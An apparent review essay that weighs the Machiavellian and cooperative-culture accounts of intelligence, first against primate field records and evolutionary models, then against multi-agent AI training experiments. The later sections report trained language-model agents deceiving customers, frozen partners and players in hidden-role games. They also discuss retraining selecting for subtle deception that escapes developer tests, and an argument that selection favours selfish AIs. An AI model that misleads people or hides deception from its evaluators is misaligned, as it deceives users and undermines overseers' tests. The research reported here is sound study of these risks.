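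In one record, a young male baboon attacked a juvenile, whose screams brought several adults running. The attacker stood on his hind legs and stared across the valley, as baboons do when they spot a predator or another troop. The adults stopped to look and did not attack him. The observers searched the valley with binoculars and found nothing.

Such records fit the functional definition of deception, but they rarely show what the animal understood. In another case, a female baboon groomed a male until he relaxed, then snatched the antelope he had caught. She may have planned to distract him, or she may have settled for grooming him and then seen a chance to take the meat. Whiten and Byrne suggest checking whether such an animal chooses a kind of grooming that relaxes its target and waits until the target is slow to react, but most of the records lack this detail.

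### The arms race between deceiving and detecting

Deception should be rare among animals that know each other well. A monkey that gives false alarms too often loses credibility and may lose the support of its allies. *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche* (Moser, Buckner and colleagues, 2023) notes that deception is less common in nature than honest communication.

How much deception listeners will tolerate depends on the cost of their mistakes, as *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, a study of wild capuchin monkeys, explains. Suppose an alarm is true with probability p. Ignoring a true alarm costs L on average, and fleeing from a false one costs F. It pays to flee when

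pL > (1 − p)F

If L is 99 times as large as F, a monkey should flee as long as more than one alarm in a hundred is true. In the earlier coin example, both kinds of mistake were equally bad, so the listener stopped believing the sender once fewer than half the reports were true. Far more false signals can persist when one kind of mistake could be fatal.

A listener that would be worse off ignoring a signal can still gain by getting better at spotting false ones. Better detection favours subtler deception, which favours still better detection. This is the arms race in the Machiavellian hypothesis. The race can produce better camouflage or sharper eyesight instead of intelligence. It favours larger brains only if animals deceive and detect through flexible behaviour, such as remembering who has lied or noticing who is watching.

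### Brain size and the deception records

If deception takes brainpower, species with larger brains should deceive more often. Richard Byrne and Nadia Corp tested this using the collected field records. Their sample contained 18 species, according to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*. They focused on the neocortex, the part of the brain involved in perception, movement and higher cognition, which is especially large in monkeys and apes.

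Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, found that species with a larger neocortex had higher rates of recorded deception, after allowing for how much observers had studied each species. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect. In the University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* (2004), Byrne explained that a deceiver has to learn quickly about many individuals, including who they are related to and their past friendships and fights.

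The group-size result is a problem for the hypothesis because researchers often use group size as a measure of social complexity. It may be a poor measure, since animals in a large herd can have simpler relationships than those in a small group. But *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (MacLean, Sandel and colleagues, 2013) found that, among six lemur species, those that typically live in larger groups did better on a test of social cognition but not on a nonsocial one.

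A link between brain size and deception also does not show that brains grew because of deception. Keeping track of relationships helps animals cooperate as well as deceive, and Byrne expected that cooperative skill would have shown a similar link to brain size if there had been a way to measure it.

### A model of runaway competition

Gavrilets and Vose, in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (2006), tested whether social competition could in principle drive the growth of intelligence. In their simulation, genes control two traits. Learning ability, a, determines how easily an individual picks up new strategies, and cerebral capacity, c, determines how many it can hold. Both traits start at zero and both are costly. A child survives to adulthood with probability

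v = exp{−½[(a/2)² + (c/2c_max)²]}

where c_max is the largest possible capacity.

Males occasionally invent strategies and copy those of others. Each strategy has a value between 0 and 1, and a male's competitive strength, m, is the sum of the values of all the strategies he knows. When two males compete, the first wins with probability

1/(1 + exp[−0.5(m₁ − m₂)])

Strategies that both males know cancel out. A male who knows four extra strategies worth 0.5 each has an advantage of 2 and wins 73% of the time. Males who win more contests father more children.

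Little happens at first, because learning ability and capacity are useless without each other and each has drawbacks. With realistic settings, it takes 5,000 to 25,000 generations before both traits appear together for long enough to be beneficial. Intelligence then rises rapidly, reaching substantial levels within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations, until the drawbacks of a large brain stop any further increase.

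In one version, learning ability reached an average of 0.36 out of 1 and capacity reached 57 out of 64. At those values, the survival formula gives about 89%, so roughly one child in nine dies because of its large brain. The average male still wins exactly half his contests, because every contest has one winner and one loser.

The model makes many simplifications. Only males compete, the population contains 50 to 150 individuals, no strategy is harmful, and males copy strategies without errors and without favouring successful individuals. Gavrilets and Vose present the model as a test of whether the explanation is plausible, not as proof.

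The strategies in the model need not be deceptive, either. They could be songs or displays of skill, as long as they help males win contests. Because the strategies spread by copying, *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* (Baimel, Juda and colleagues, 2021) classifies the model as a version of the cultural account. That fits how the strategies spread, but their benefits are purely competitive. A strategy that every male knows gives none of them an advantage, whereas a better way of finding food can help everyone who learns it.

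### Shared goals

In *Cooperation and human cognition* (2007), Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello argue that human thinking depends on shared intentionality, the ability and motivation to pursue a goal together. When two people carry a table, each knows that the other has the same goal and adjusts to the other's role. If human ancestors needed partners to get food, those better at coordinating and sharing useful information would have eaten more. Selection would then have favoured skills such as pointing and following another person's attention.

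Chimpanzees often seem to understand others better as rivals than as helpers. In experiments by Hare and Tomasello (2004), chimpanzees had trouble finding hidden food when a person helpfully pointed to the right container, but did better when a person reached for the container as if to take the food. Young children readily understand helpful pointing.

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) made a broader comparison in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes. On tests of social learning, communication and understanding others' intentions, the children succeeded about three-quarters of the time and the apes about a third. If human brains had become better at everything, the children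 should have done better on both kinds of test.

But the tests may have favoured the children, because the apes had to interact with humans rather than other apes. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that baboons and macaques scored much like apes on these tests, despite their smaller brains. This could mean the social advantage is specific to humans, or that the tests miss much of what other primates do well. The social tests also measured communication and learning more than competition, so they cannot show that competition was unimportant in human evolution.

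### Accumulated knowledge

The cultural brain hypothesis, which Michael Muthukrishna, Joseph Henrich and colleagues modelled in 2018, is based on the value of learning what others already know. According to Baimel and colleagues, learning from others builds up a stock of useful knowledge, such as how to find food or make tools. This favours brains that can acquire, store and pass on more of it. Better learners then add to the stock, which makes a larger brain still more useful.

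Suppose each generation learns a fraction f of what the previous one knew and adds ten discoveries. The stock eventually settles at 10/(1 − f) items:

| Fraction learned | Size of the stock |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 |
| 0.55 | 22 |
| 0.90 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 200 |

The same improvement in learning adds two items to the stock of knowledge when learning is poor and 100 when it is already good. This may help explain why humans accumulated so much more knowledge than other apes.

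In this account, people evolved the ability to understand other minds mainly because it helped them learn from others. A child who can tell what a toolmaker is trying to do can copy the important steps and ignore accidents. But what people learn from others can include tactics for dealing with rivals, so a good cultural learner may learn to deceive.

### Shared childcare

In *Mothers and Others* (2009), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy traced human cooperation to shared childcare. Human children depend on adults for many years, and Hrdy argued that early human mothers could not have raised them without help from fathers, grandmothers, older children and others. Infants who were good at getting and keeping the attention of several carers were more likely to survive. Natural selection would therefore have favoured an interest in other people's feelings and intentions. Hrdy thought this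 interest evolved before the largest increases in brain size.

Comparisons with other primates support part of this account. Judith Burkart and colleagues (2014) tested how readily members of 15 primate species, including humans, would provide food for their group. The species in which mothers got the most help with their young were the most generous. But marmosets, which share childcare extensively, have small brains. Shared childcare may explain why humans are so willing to help and to share attention, but it can't by itself explain human intelligence.

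### Children who copied when it cost them

Baimel and colleagues designed an experiment in which copying and strategic thinking would lead to different choices. They tested 280 children aged about three to seven in the Vancouver area. In each round, a proposer divided four stickers between two baskets, a responder took one basket, and the proposer kept the other. The children first watched two adults play three rounds, then played four rounds as the proposer against the same responder.

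There were four versions of the demonstration. The table combines the predictions, which Baimel and colleagues set out for each version, with the children's choices in the first round:

| What the child saw | A cultural learner would choose | A strategist would choose | Children who split the stickers evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because a box hid the baskets | No particular split | No particular split | 62% |
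| A 2–2 split | 2–2 | Same as with no information | 91% |
| A 3–1 split, with the responder taking 1 | 3–1 | 3–1 or 4–0 | 28% |
| A 3–1 split, with the responder taking 3 | 3–1 | 2–2 | 28% |

The most informative comparison is between the last two rows, where the children in both groups saw a 3–1 split, but one responder was generous and the other was greedy. Only 28% in each group split the stickers evenly, whereas the two groups should have behaved differently if the children had used this information about their partner. With the greedy responder, a child who copied the adult got one sticker a round and could have had two. The children adjusted only slightly over the four rounds, and the adult's example still mattered more in the last round than their own experience.

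The adult proposer also performed five actions that had no effect on the game, such as tapping and shuffling the stickers. Children who were better at understanding other people's thoughts and feelings copied fewer of these actions, as expected if this ability helps them learn selectively. The ability was not reliably linked to choosing the most profitable split, though the estimates were imprecise.

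The children may have taken the adults' behaviour as a guide to how they should play. Baimel and colleagues accept this possibility, which fits the cultural account's prediction that children learn local norms. The demonstrator's presence may also have encouraged copying, but this would not explain why some children copied more selectively than others. A follow-up with 39 more children replicated the main result for the even split and the greedy responder, and checked how children understood the rules.

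The results are better evidence about how young children learn than about why human ancestors evolved larger brains. All the children came from one region, and people may become more strategic with age, although older children in this sample did not. The results count against the idea that children readily use what they know about a partner to get more for themselves. But the game gave the children no opportunity to deceive anyone, so the results do not show whether deception was important in human evolution.

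### Food as a rival explanation

Both accounts assume that social life drove the growth of the brain, but finding food may have mattered more. Ripe fruit is scattered across a forest and available only at certain times, so an animal that eats it has to remember where and when to look. Alex DeCasien and colleagues (2017) compared more than 140 primate species in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. After allowing for body size and evolutionary relationships, they found that diet predicted brain size better than several measures of social life, including group size.

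Defenders of the social account reply that a rich diet may explain how a species can fuel a large brain, but not what the brain is for. Fruit provides more usable energy than leaves, and the extra energy could fuel a brain that evolved for social problems. Comparing diets and brain sizes cannot easily separate these explanations. Outside primates, a 2017 study that Byrne co-wrote found that woodpecker species living in stable social groups had smaller brains.

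Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner (2018) took a different approach in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*. They built a model of how much energy a growing body can spend on its brain, then varied the problems the brain had to solve. The model produced brains and bodies of human size with this mixture:

- 60% problems that individuals face alone in their environment
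- 30% environmental problems that they solve by cooperating
- 10% competition between groups

Competition between individuals drives the growth of intelligence in Gavrilets and Vose's model but was unimportant in González-Forero and Gardner's. The percentages from the second model depend on its assumptions, so they are not direct measurements of the past. González-Forero and Gardner also suggest that culture may have strongly promoted brain growth.

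Human deception may have an ecological origin. Moser and colleagues connect it with hunting, in which people mimic animals to get close to their prey. If this is right, people may have developed some of their skill at deception by fooling animals instead of each other.

### Is "Machiavellian" the right word?

Some researchers whose observations support the hypothesis dislike its name. The Montreal Review's *Machiavellian intelligence in primates and Machiavelli* quotes de Waal, who felt uncomfortable calling chimpanzees Machiavellian. A male also needs intelligence to wait for the right moment to make peace with a rival, but "Machiavellian" suggests one-upmanship and leaves out reconciliation, sensitivity to others and the exchange of favours.

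Shirley Strum, who studied wild baboons in Kenya, made a similar objection with Deborah Forster and Edwin Hutchins in *Why Machiavellian intelligence may not be Machiavellian* (1997). They argued that much of a baboon's social skill develops as the animals respond to one another, whereas the word "Machiavellian" suggests a lone schemer who plans everything in advance. Strum's earlier fieldwork had also shown that male baboons benefited greatly from friendships that took a long time to build.

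The disagreement is partly about how broad the hypothesis should be. Byrne's entry *Machiavellian Intelligence* (2022), in the Encyclopedia of Animal Cognition and Behavior, defines the challenge of group life as balancing cooperation and competition. Almost any evidence of social skill fits this version, including much of the evidence for shared goals. Baimel and colleagues tested a narrower version, in which individuals gain by reasoning one step further than their rivals. The narrower version makes clearer predictions, but evidence against it counts less against the broader one.

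### When cooperation selects for deception

Cooperation may itself be a cause of deception. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, modelled a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs an individual c and gives its partner b. The population can contain three types:

- **Conditional cooperators** try to cooperate only with those who cooperate.
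- **Honest defectors** never cooperate and do not hide it.
- **Tactical deceivers** never cooperate either, but pay a cost d to conceal this.

Conditional cooperators mistakenly help honest defectors in a fraction s of their interactions. They also fail to recognise a deceiver with probability q, so they help deceivers in a fraction q + s − qs of interactions.

Suppose b = 1.5, c = 0.5, d = 0.1 and s = 0.2, and nearly everyone is a conditional cooperator. A cooperator earns 1 per round and an honest defector earns 0.3. If q = 0.8, a deceiver gets help 84% of the time and earns 1.16, so deceivers spread. Once they have replaced the cooperators, nobody is left to deceive, and each deceiver earns −0.1. Honest defectors, who earn 0, then take over. If q = 0.5, a deceiver among cooperators earns only 0.8, and cooperation survives.

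Deception can last if cooperators get better at spotting it as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson model this by setting q equal to the share of the population that does not deceive. With the numbers above, the population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers, all earning 0.35. An honest defector would earn only 0.15, so honest defection cannot spread. Deceivers can survive here only because there are cooperators to exploit, and they do better than honest defectors only because cooperators try to avoid helping defectors.

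*Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (2012), an earlier paper also by McNally, Jackson and a colleague, found a related result in a model where small neural networks evolved in size and structure while playing social dilemmas. As groups became more cooperative, selection favoured larger networks, because reciprocity requires an individual to keep track of its partner's behaviour. Intelligent strategies could then start an arms race that favoured still more intelligence. In these models, cooperation comes first and creates the conditions for Machiavellian competition, so the two accounts could describe different stages of the same process.

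McNally and Jackson also tested their prediction on 24 primate species. They scored each species from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for others' young. When they controlled for neocortex size, research effort and evolutionary relationships, species with higher scores had more recorded deception (p = 0.010 for free-ranging animals). Neocortex size had no significant effect once the analysis included cooperation, which seems to conflict with Byrne and Corp's result. But the estimated effect of neocortex size in free-ranging animals was imprecise (0.83, with a standard error of 0.63), so a sizeable effect remains possible.

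McNally and Jackson call this initial support, because nearly all the deception records are anecdotes and the cooperation scores don't measure how often a species cooperates. The comparison also cannot show whether cooperation or deception came first. A species that cooperates in more ways may have a richer social life, with more occasions for deception of every kind. One of the three points in the cooperation score is for forming coalitions, which supporters of the Machiavellian hypothesis already count as evidence for their account.

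## How well each account predicts trained agents

The two accounts were developed to explain human evolution, but each also implies predictions about trained agents that experiments could contradict. If the Machiavellian hypothesis carries over, competition should produce more general skills than shared goals do, and agents should deceive more as their social skill grows or competition intensifies. If the cooperative-culture accounts carry over, shared goals should produce the more general skills, and self-interested agents should struggle to cooperate without norms inherited from others.

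Training can show what agents of a given size learn from rivals and from partners. It can't show why human brains grew, because a designer fixes the size of a network before training starts.

### Skill from competition

Competition gives learners a reason to keep changing. In the two-room game, if the hider chooses room A 60% of the time, the seeker gains by always searching A, which gives the hider a reason to move to B. The two drivers on the narrow road have no such reason once both keep left, because a driver who tries the right earns 0 instead of 1, so both stop exploring. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) uses this contrast to explain why self-play has done so well in zero-sum games but often produces cooperative agents that cannot adapt to partners they did not train with.

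In the best-known demonstration, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite reward. Agents received no direct reward for touching objects.

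After about 25 million games, hiders learned to build forts out of boxes. After 100 million, seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and 10 million games later hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena. By 380 million games, seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort. Hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

Teammates shared a reward and divided the work, so these agents were not pure competitors. Teams of three hiders locked 36% more boxes than a lone hider. The agents' skills carried over only modestly to five new tasks, which included counting hidden objects and building a shelter. On three of the five, the hide-and-seek agents beat both untrained networks and agents trained to explore, by small margins.

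Language models have since shown broader transfer. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models by self-play on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn Poker. In Kuhn Poker, each player holds one card from a deck of three. A player with the middle card who faces a bet loses 1 chip by folding. Calling wins 2 chips if the rival is bluffing with the lowest card and loses 2 if the rival has the highest. If a share p of such bets are bluffs, calling earns 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 on average, which beats folding when p is above 1/4. A model therefore has to learn both when to call and how to avoid bluffing so often that its rival gains by calling.

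The researchers then tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning, none of which involved another player. For comparison, they trained copies of each model to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model:

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
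| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

This fits Humphrey's explanation of why apes do well on laboratory tests. But the large gains were all in base models, which have had little training beyond predicting text and may benefit from almost any practice at reasoning. Imitation alone produced more than half of the smallest Qwen model's improvement. The DeepSeek model, which already had extensive reasoning training, gained only 1.4 points.

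The habits that carried over from games to mathematics were not especially social. Models worked through problems case by case in 72% of late games and 71% of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. But training against improving rivals seemed to matter. When models trained against a fixed Gemini model, their win rate rose from zero to 62.5% while their reasoning scores levelled off.

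### Skill from shared goals

Jha and colleagues kept cooperative agents learning by varying their surroundings instead of their partners. They used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks work in the same kitchen and share a reward for every dish they deliver. Earlier researchers had mostly trained agents in one of five kitchens. Jha's team wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and trained a small network with a copy of itself in a stream of new ones.

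The researchers compared training in many kitchens with two methods that vary the partner in a single kitchen. One trains against a population of partners at different stages of learning, and the other makes the partner's moves partly random. All the agents trained for 3 billion steps. In 100 new kitchens with unfamiliar partners, agents from both single-kitchen methods scored zero, while those trained in many kitchens cooperated successfully. The agents trained in many kitchens also did better with unfamiliar partners in the five original kitchens, which they had never seen.

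Eighty people then played with the agents in two of those kitchens. The random-partner agents, which had trained in those two kitchens, helped people deliver the most dishes. But people rated the many-kitchen agents more adaptable and less frustrating, and bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents had learned a general norm of keeping out of the way.

This is good evidence that training agents on shared goals can teach them skills that work with strangers, at least when tasks vary enough. But those strangers had the same goal as the agents. In Melting Pot, agents trained with shared rewards did badly among strangers willing to exploit them.

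### The same model in both settings

SPIRAL had no cooperative games and Overcooked has no competition, so neither experiment can say which builds more skill. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, came closer by training copies of Qwen3-4B on different games. Two were competitive, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker. The third was a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own and have to rely on hints. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks when the model worked alone, in a system where models debate, and in one where they collaborate:

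| Training | Alone | Debating | Collaborating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn Poker | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Hanabi | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| All three games | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive training helps most in debate and cooperative training helps most in collaboration. The debate scores fit this, but in collaboration the model trained on poker, a competitive game, scored the same as the model trained on Hanabi, a cooperative one. When the models worked alone, the Hanabi model scored between the two models trained on competitive games. Most of these gaps amount to a few answers, and one of the seven benchmarks has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer there raises the average by almost half a point. The model trained on all three games did best in both debate and collaboration,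 which neither account would have predicted if only one kind of pressure mattered.

### The predictions against the evidence

| Prediction | Account | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing with improving rivals builds skill that carries over | Machiavellian | Supported | Zero-sum games raised reasoning scores |
| One setting builds more general skill than the other | Both, in opposite directions | Untested at a useful scale | The one direct comparison had no clear winner |
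| Shared goals teach agents to work with strangers | Cooperative-culture | Supported where interests agree | Agents from many kitchens adapted to new partners |
| Deception grows with social skill | Machiavellian | Contradicted as a general rule | Training on hidden-role games changed the kind of deception more than the amount |
| Deception grows with competition | Machiavellian | Supported | Merchants invented more features when their products were nearly identical |
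| Self-interested agents need inherited norms to cooperate | Cooperative-culture | Contradicted for pairs, untested for large groups | Networks with random starting weights learned to reciprocate |
| Knowledge builds up over generations of agents | Cooperative-culture | Untested | In the donation game, one model of three improved, with no control for selection |

The evidence on social skill is the most damaging to the Machiavellian hypothesis. The model that He and colleagues trained on hidden-role games came to win far more often without becoming clearly more deceptive. In a tournament of 17 games, its rating rose in hidden-role games but did not change significantly in bluffing games. Closely related OpenAI models also differed greatly in how often they deceived in the death-room game, which is hard to explain by a link between skill and deception. However, He and colleagues' model did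 move towards accusations that other players could not disprove, which fits an arms race, where better detection should favour subtler deception.

Competition seems to increase deception, but this hardly helps decide between the accounts, because supporters of the cooperative-culture accounts also expect people to mislead rivals more than partners. Deception doesn't require competition, since shopping assistants with no rival sellers learned to mislead customers who judged them too early.

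Agents can learn to cooperate without norms inherited from human text, as LOLA agents and the agents that Weis and colleagues trained with mixed partners did. Inherited norms are not sufficient either, because Piche's language models started with some and lost them in training. In larger groups, however, nobody has shown selfish networks inventing and enforcing a costly norm from nothing, because the designers of the experiments with taboos and public sanctions supplied either the rule or the motive to punish.

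### Where training differs from evolution

Developers choose what trained agents are rewarded for, whereas no one chose what natural selection would favour in apes. A developer can remove the dilemma by rewarding two agents for their combined score. This control makes cooperation easier to produce than either account suggests, but it can also be used to encourage deception. The bonus for misleading observers in Rescue the General, for example, made deception easier to produce. Training results are therefore better evidence of what a reward encourages than of what social life must produce.

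Copies share weights, which seems like a strong reason to expect them to cooperate. Biologists expect an animal to help a relative when rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative, and r is their relatedness, from 0 for strangers to 1 for clones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always gives the partner more than it costs the cooperator, so by this rule clones should cooperate.

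Piche's models learned to defect even though they were copies of each other, because rewarding each model separately in effect sets r to 0, however similar the weights are. Floreano's identical robots never evolved to deceive each other, even when the researchers bred them by individual scores, because the same genes spread whichever robot scored highest. Shared weights push agents towards cooperation only if the learning rule counts the benefit to an agent's copies.

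In zero-sum games, sharing weights also keeps the arms race balanced, because whenever the model improves in one role, it meets a stronger opponent in the other. This saves computation but is not essential. Baker and colleagues found that hide-and-seek agents with separate weights also went through all six stages, but more slowly.

**Developers can rerun a generation.** This makes claims about trained agents much easier to test than claims about evolution. Tran and Yu could copy a running market and change a single price, but no biologist can repeat evolution with the alliances removed. Reruns also let a developer discard a model that turned out to deceive. This favours honesty if the developer's tests catch most deception, but repeated discarding could select for subtle deception if the tests miss it.

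**Partners may be frozen.** Gazelles evolve in response to faster cheetahs, but a language model with fixed weights can't learn from one encounter to the next. Training against a frozen partner usually favours deception, as when a small Qwen model learned to mislead a much larger frozen one. It also favours narrow skill. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model on Kuhn Poker against a fixed expert, it scored zero in all five other games, whereas a model trained by self-play did reasonably well in them.

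But frozen partners can also stabilize learning. He et al. compared three training arrangements by how often the model later won unfamiliar games. Its best win rate was 54% when it trained beside frozen teammates, about 47% when it controlled its whole team, and 43% when it played both sides, where its output later degenerated. In Weis's experiment, fixed strategies that responded in different ways led the learners to cooperate. The effect of a frozen partner seems to depend on whether it can be fooled and whether it reciprocates.

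**Language models learn from human culture first.** Humans competed and cooperated long before they could write, but a language model learns from human writing before it interacts with another agent. This fits the cooperative-culture accounts of where social skill comes from, but learning from human writing doesn't favour cooperation, because that writing also contains advice on manipulation. Language models are also weaker evidence about the origins of social skill, since a model may have read about a strategy instead of discovering it. Small networks trained from scratch avoid this problem, but their environments are far simpler than an ape's.

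### Carrying evolution over to AI

Despite these differences, several researchers have argued that AI will follow a similar course. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who plays Go alone and tries to surround as much of the board as possible. The best plan is to line the edge with stones, and once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent makes it a game that people have studied for millennia. The paper uses the term "autocurriculum" for a series of challenges that agents create for one another.

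Such challenges can come from competition, for which they cite Humphrey, or from cooperation. For example, a rule that protects a shared lake creates a new dilemma over who should enforce it, and the enforcers then need watching. Perolat's apple-gathering agents reached the first step of this sequence when their beam created a second dilemma.

The best objection is that challenges can repeat in a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, each player always has a reason to switch, yet neither learns anything new. Leibo's team accept this, and add that other animals face the same pressures but haven't built cities. They answer that people's unusually long cultural memory stops them from repeating old cycles. Developers can partly imitate this by training agents against many past opponents. Even so, the hide-and-seek agents stopped developing new strategies after the sixth stage, and Baker and colleagues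 doubt that their simulated environment allows many more.

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, combine the two accounts. They argue that a fixed body of text limits what a model can learn from it, so further progress will need agents that keep generating new experience for one another. Arms races would sharpen particular skills. Lasting relationships would lead to reciprocity, then to cheating, detecting cheats and evading detection. Social learning would spread what worked, and language would let it accumulate.

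They concede that each of these has had only partial success in AI and that existing multi-agent methods do not produce innovations that build on one another. In two-player zero-sum games, the range of useful strategies shrinks as players improve. Imitation can also crowd out discovery, since copying takes less effort. A stronger objection is that models may not need other agents to improve. Liu and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 improved dramatically through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and their own self-play added little to a model trained this way. But someone has to supply those problems, and social learning might remove that bottleneck.

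Dan Hendrycks is more pessimistic in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), where he expects competition to spread AIs with selfish traits. Natural selection needs variation, inheritance, and differences in how many copies each variant leaves. AI systems vary, developers build new ones from old ones, and the successful ones get more use. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on that paper, counts a trait as selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. Even an AI that helps people build smarter but less understandable successors would count as selfish. On this definition, the argument predicts growing influence more directly than deception.

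Whether selection favours selfishness depends on who does the selecting. George Price's equation, from a paper that Hendrycks cites, gives the change in the average of a trait z in one generation as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where w is the number of copies each individual leaves and w̄ is its average, assuming that copies inherit the trait exactly. Suppose half of all AI agents are manipulative. If customers adopt these 1.2 times as often as the rest, their share rises from 50% to 54.5% in a generation. If audits cut that figure to 0.8, it falls to 44.4%. The equation is the same in both cases, and only the sign of the covariance changes.

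In the CoopEval simulations, the spread of successful models reduced cooperation without an institution and increased it with one. Leibo and colleagues describe a similar idea about human evolution, that groups gradually made the species tamer by punishing violent members. Hendrycks's argument is strongest where selectors can't see what they are selecting, as with the buyers who fell for invented features in product listings.

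More recent claims are narrower and easier to test. Liu's team argue that zero-sum games naturally develop reasoning that carries over to other tasks, but Yuan's model also improved after training on Hanabi, a cooperative game, so the benefit is not limited to zero-sum games. Jha's team start from Tomasello's idea that people cooperate by reasoning about shared intentions. In their experiment, however, a program generated the endless variety of kitchens, whereas in an autocurriculum the agents would have to create that variety for one another. Jha's team also warn that nobody knows whether a similar method could train a machine to harm people it has never met.
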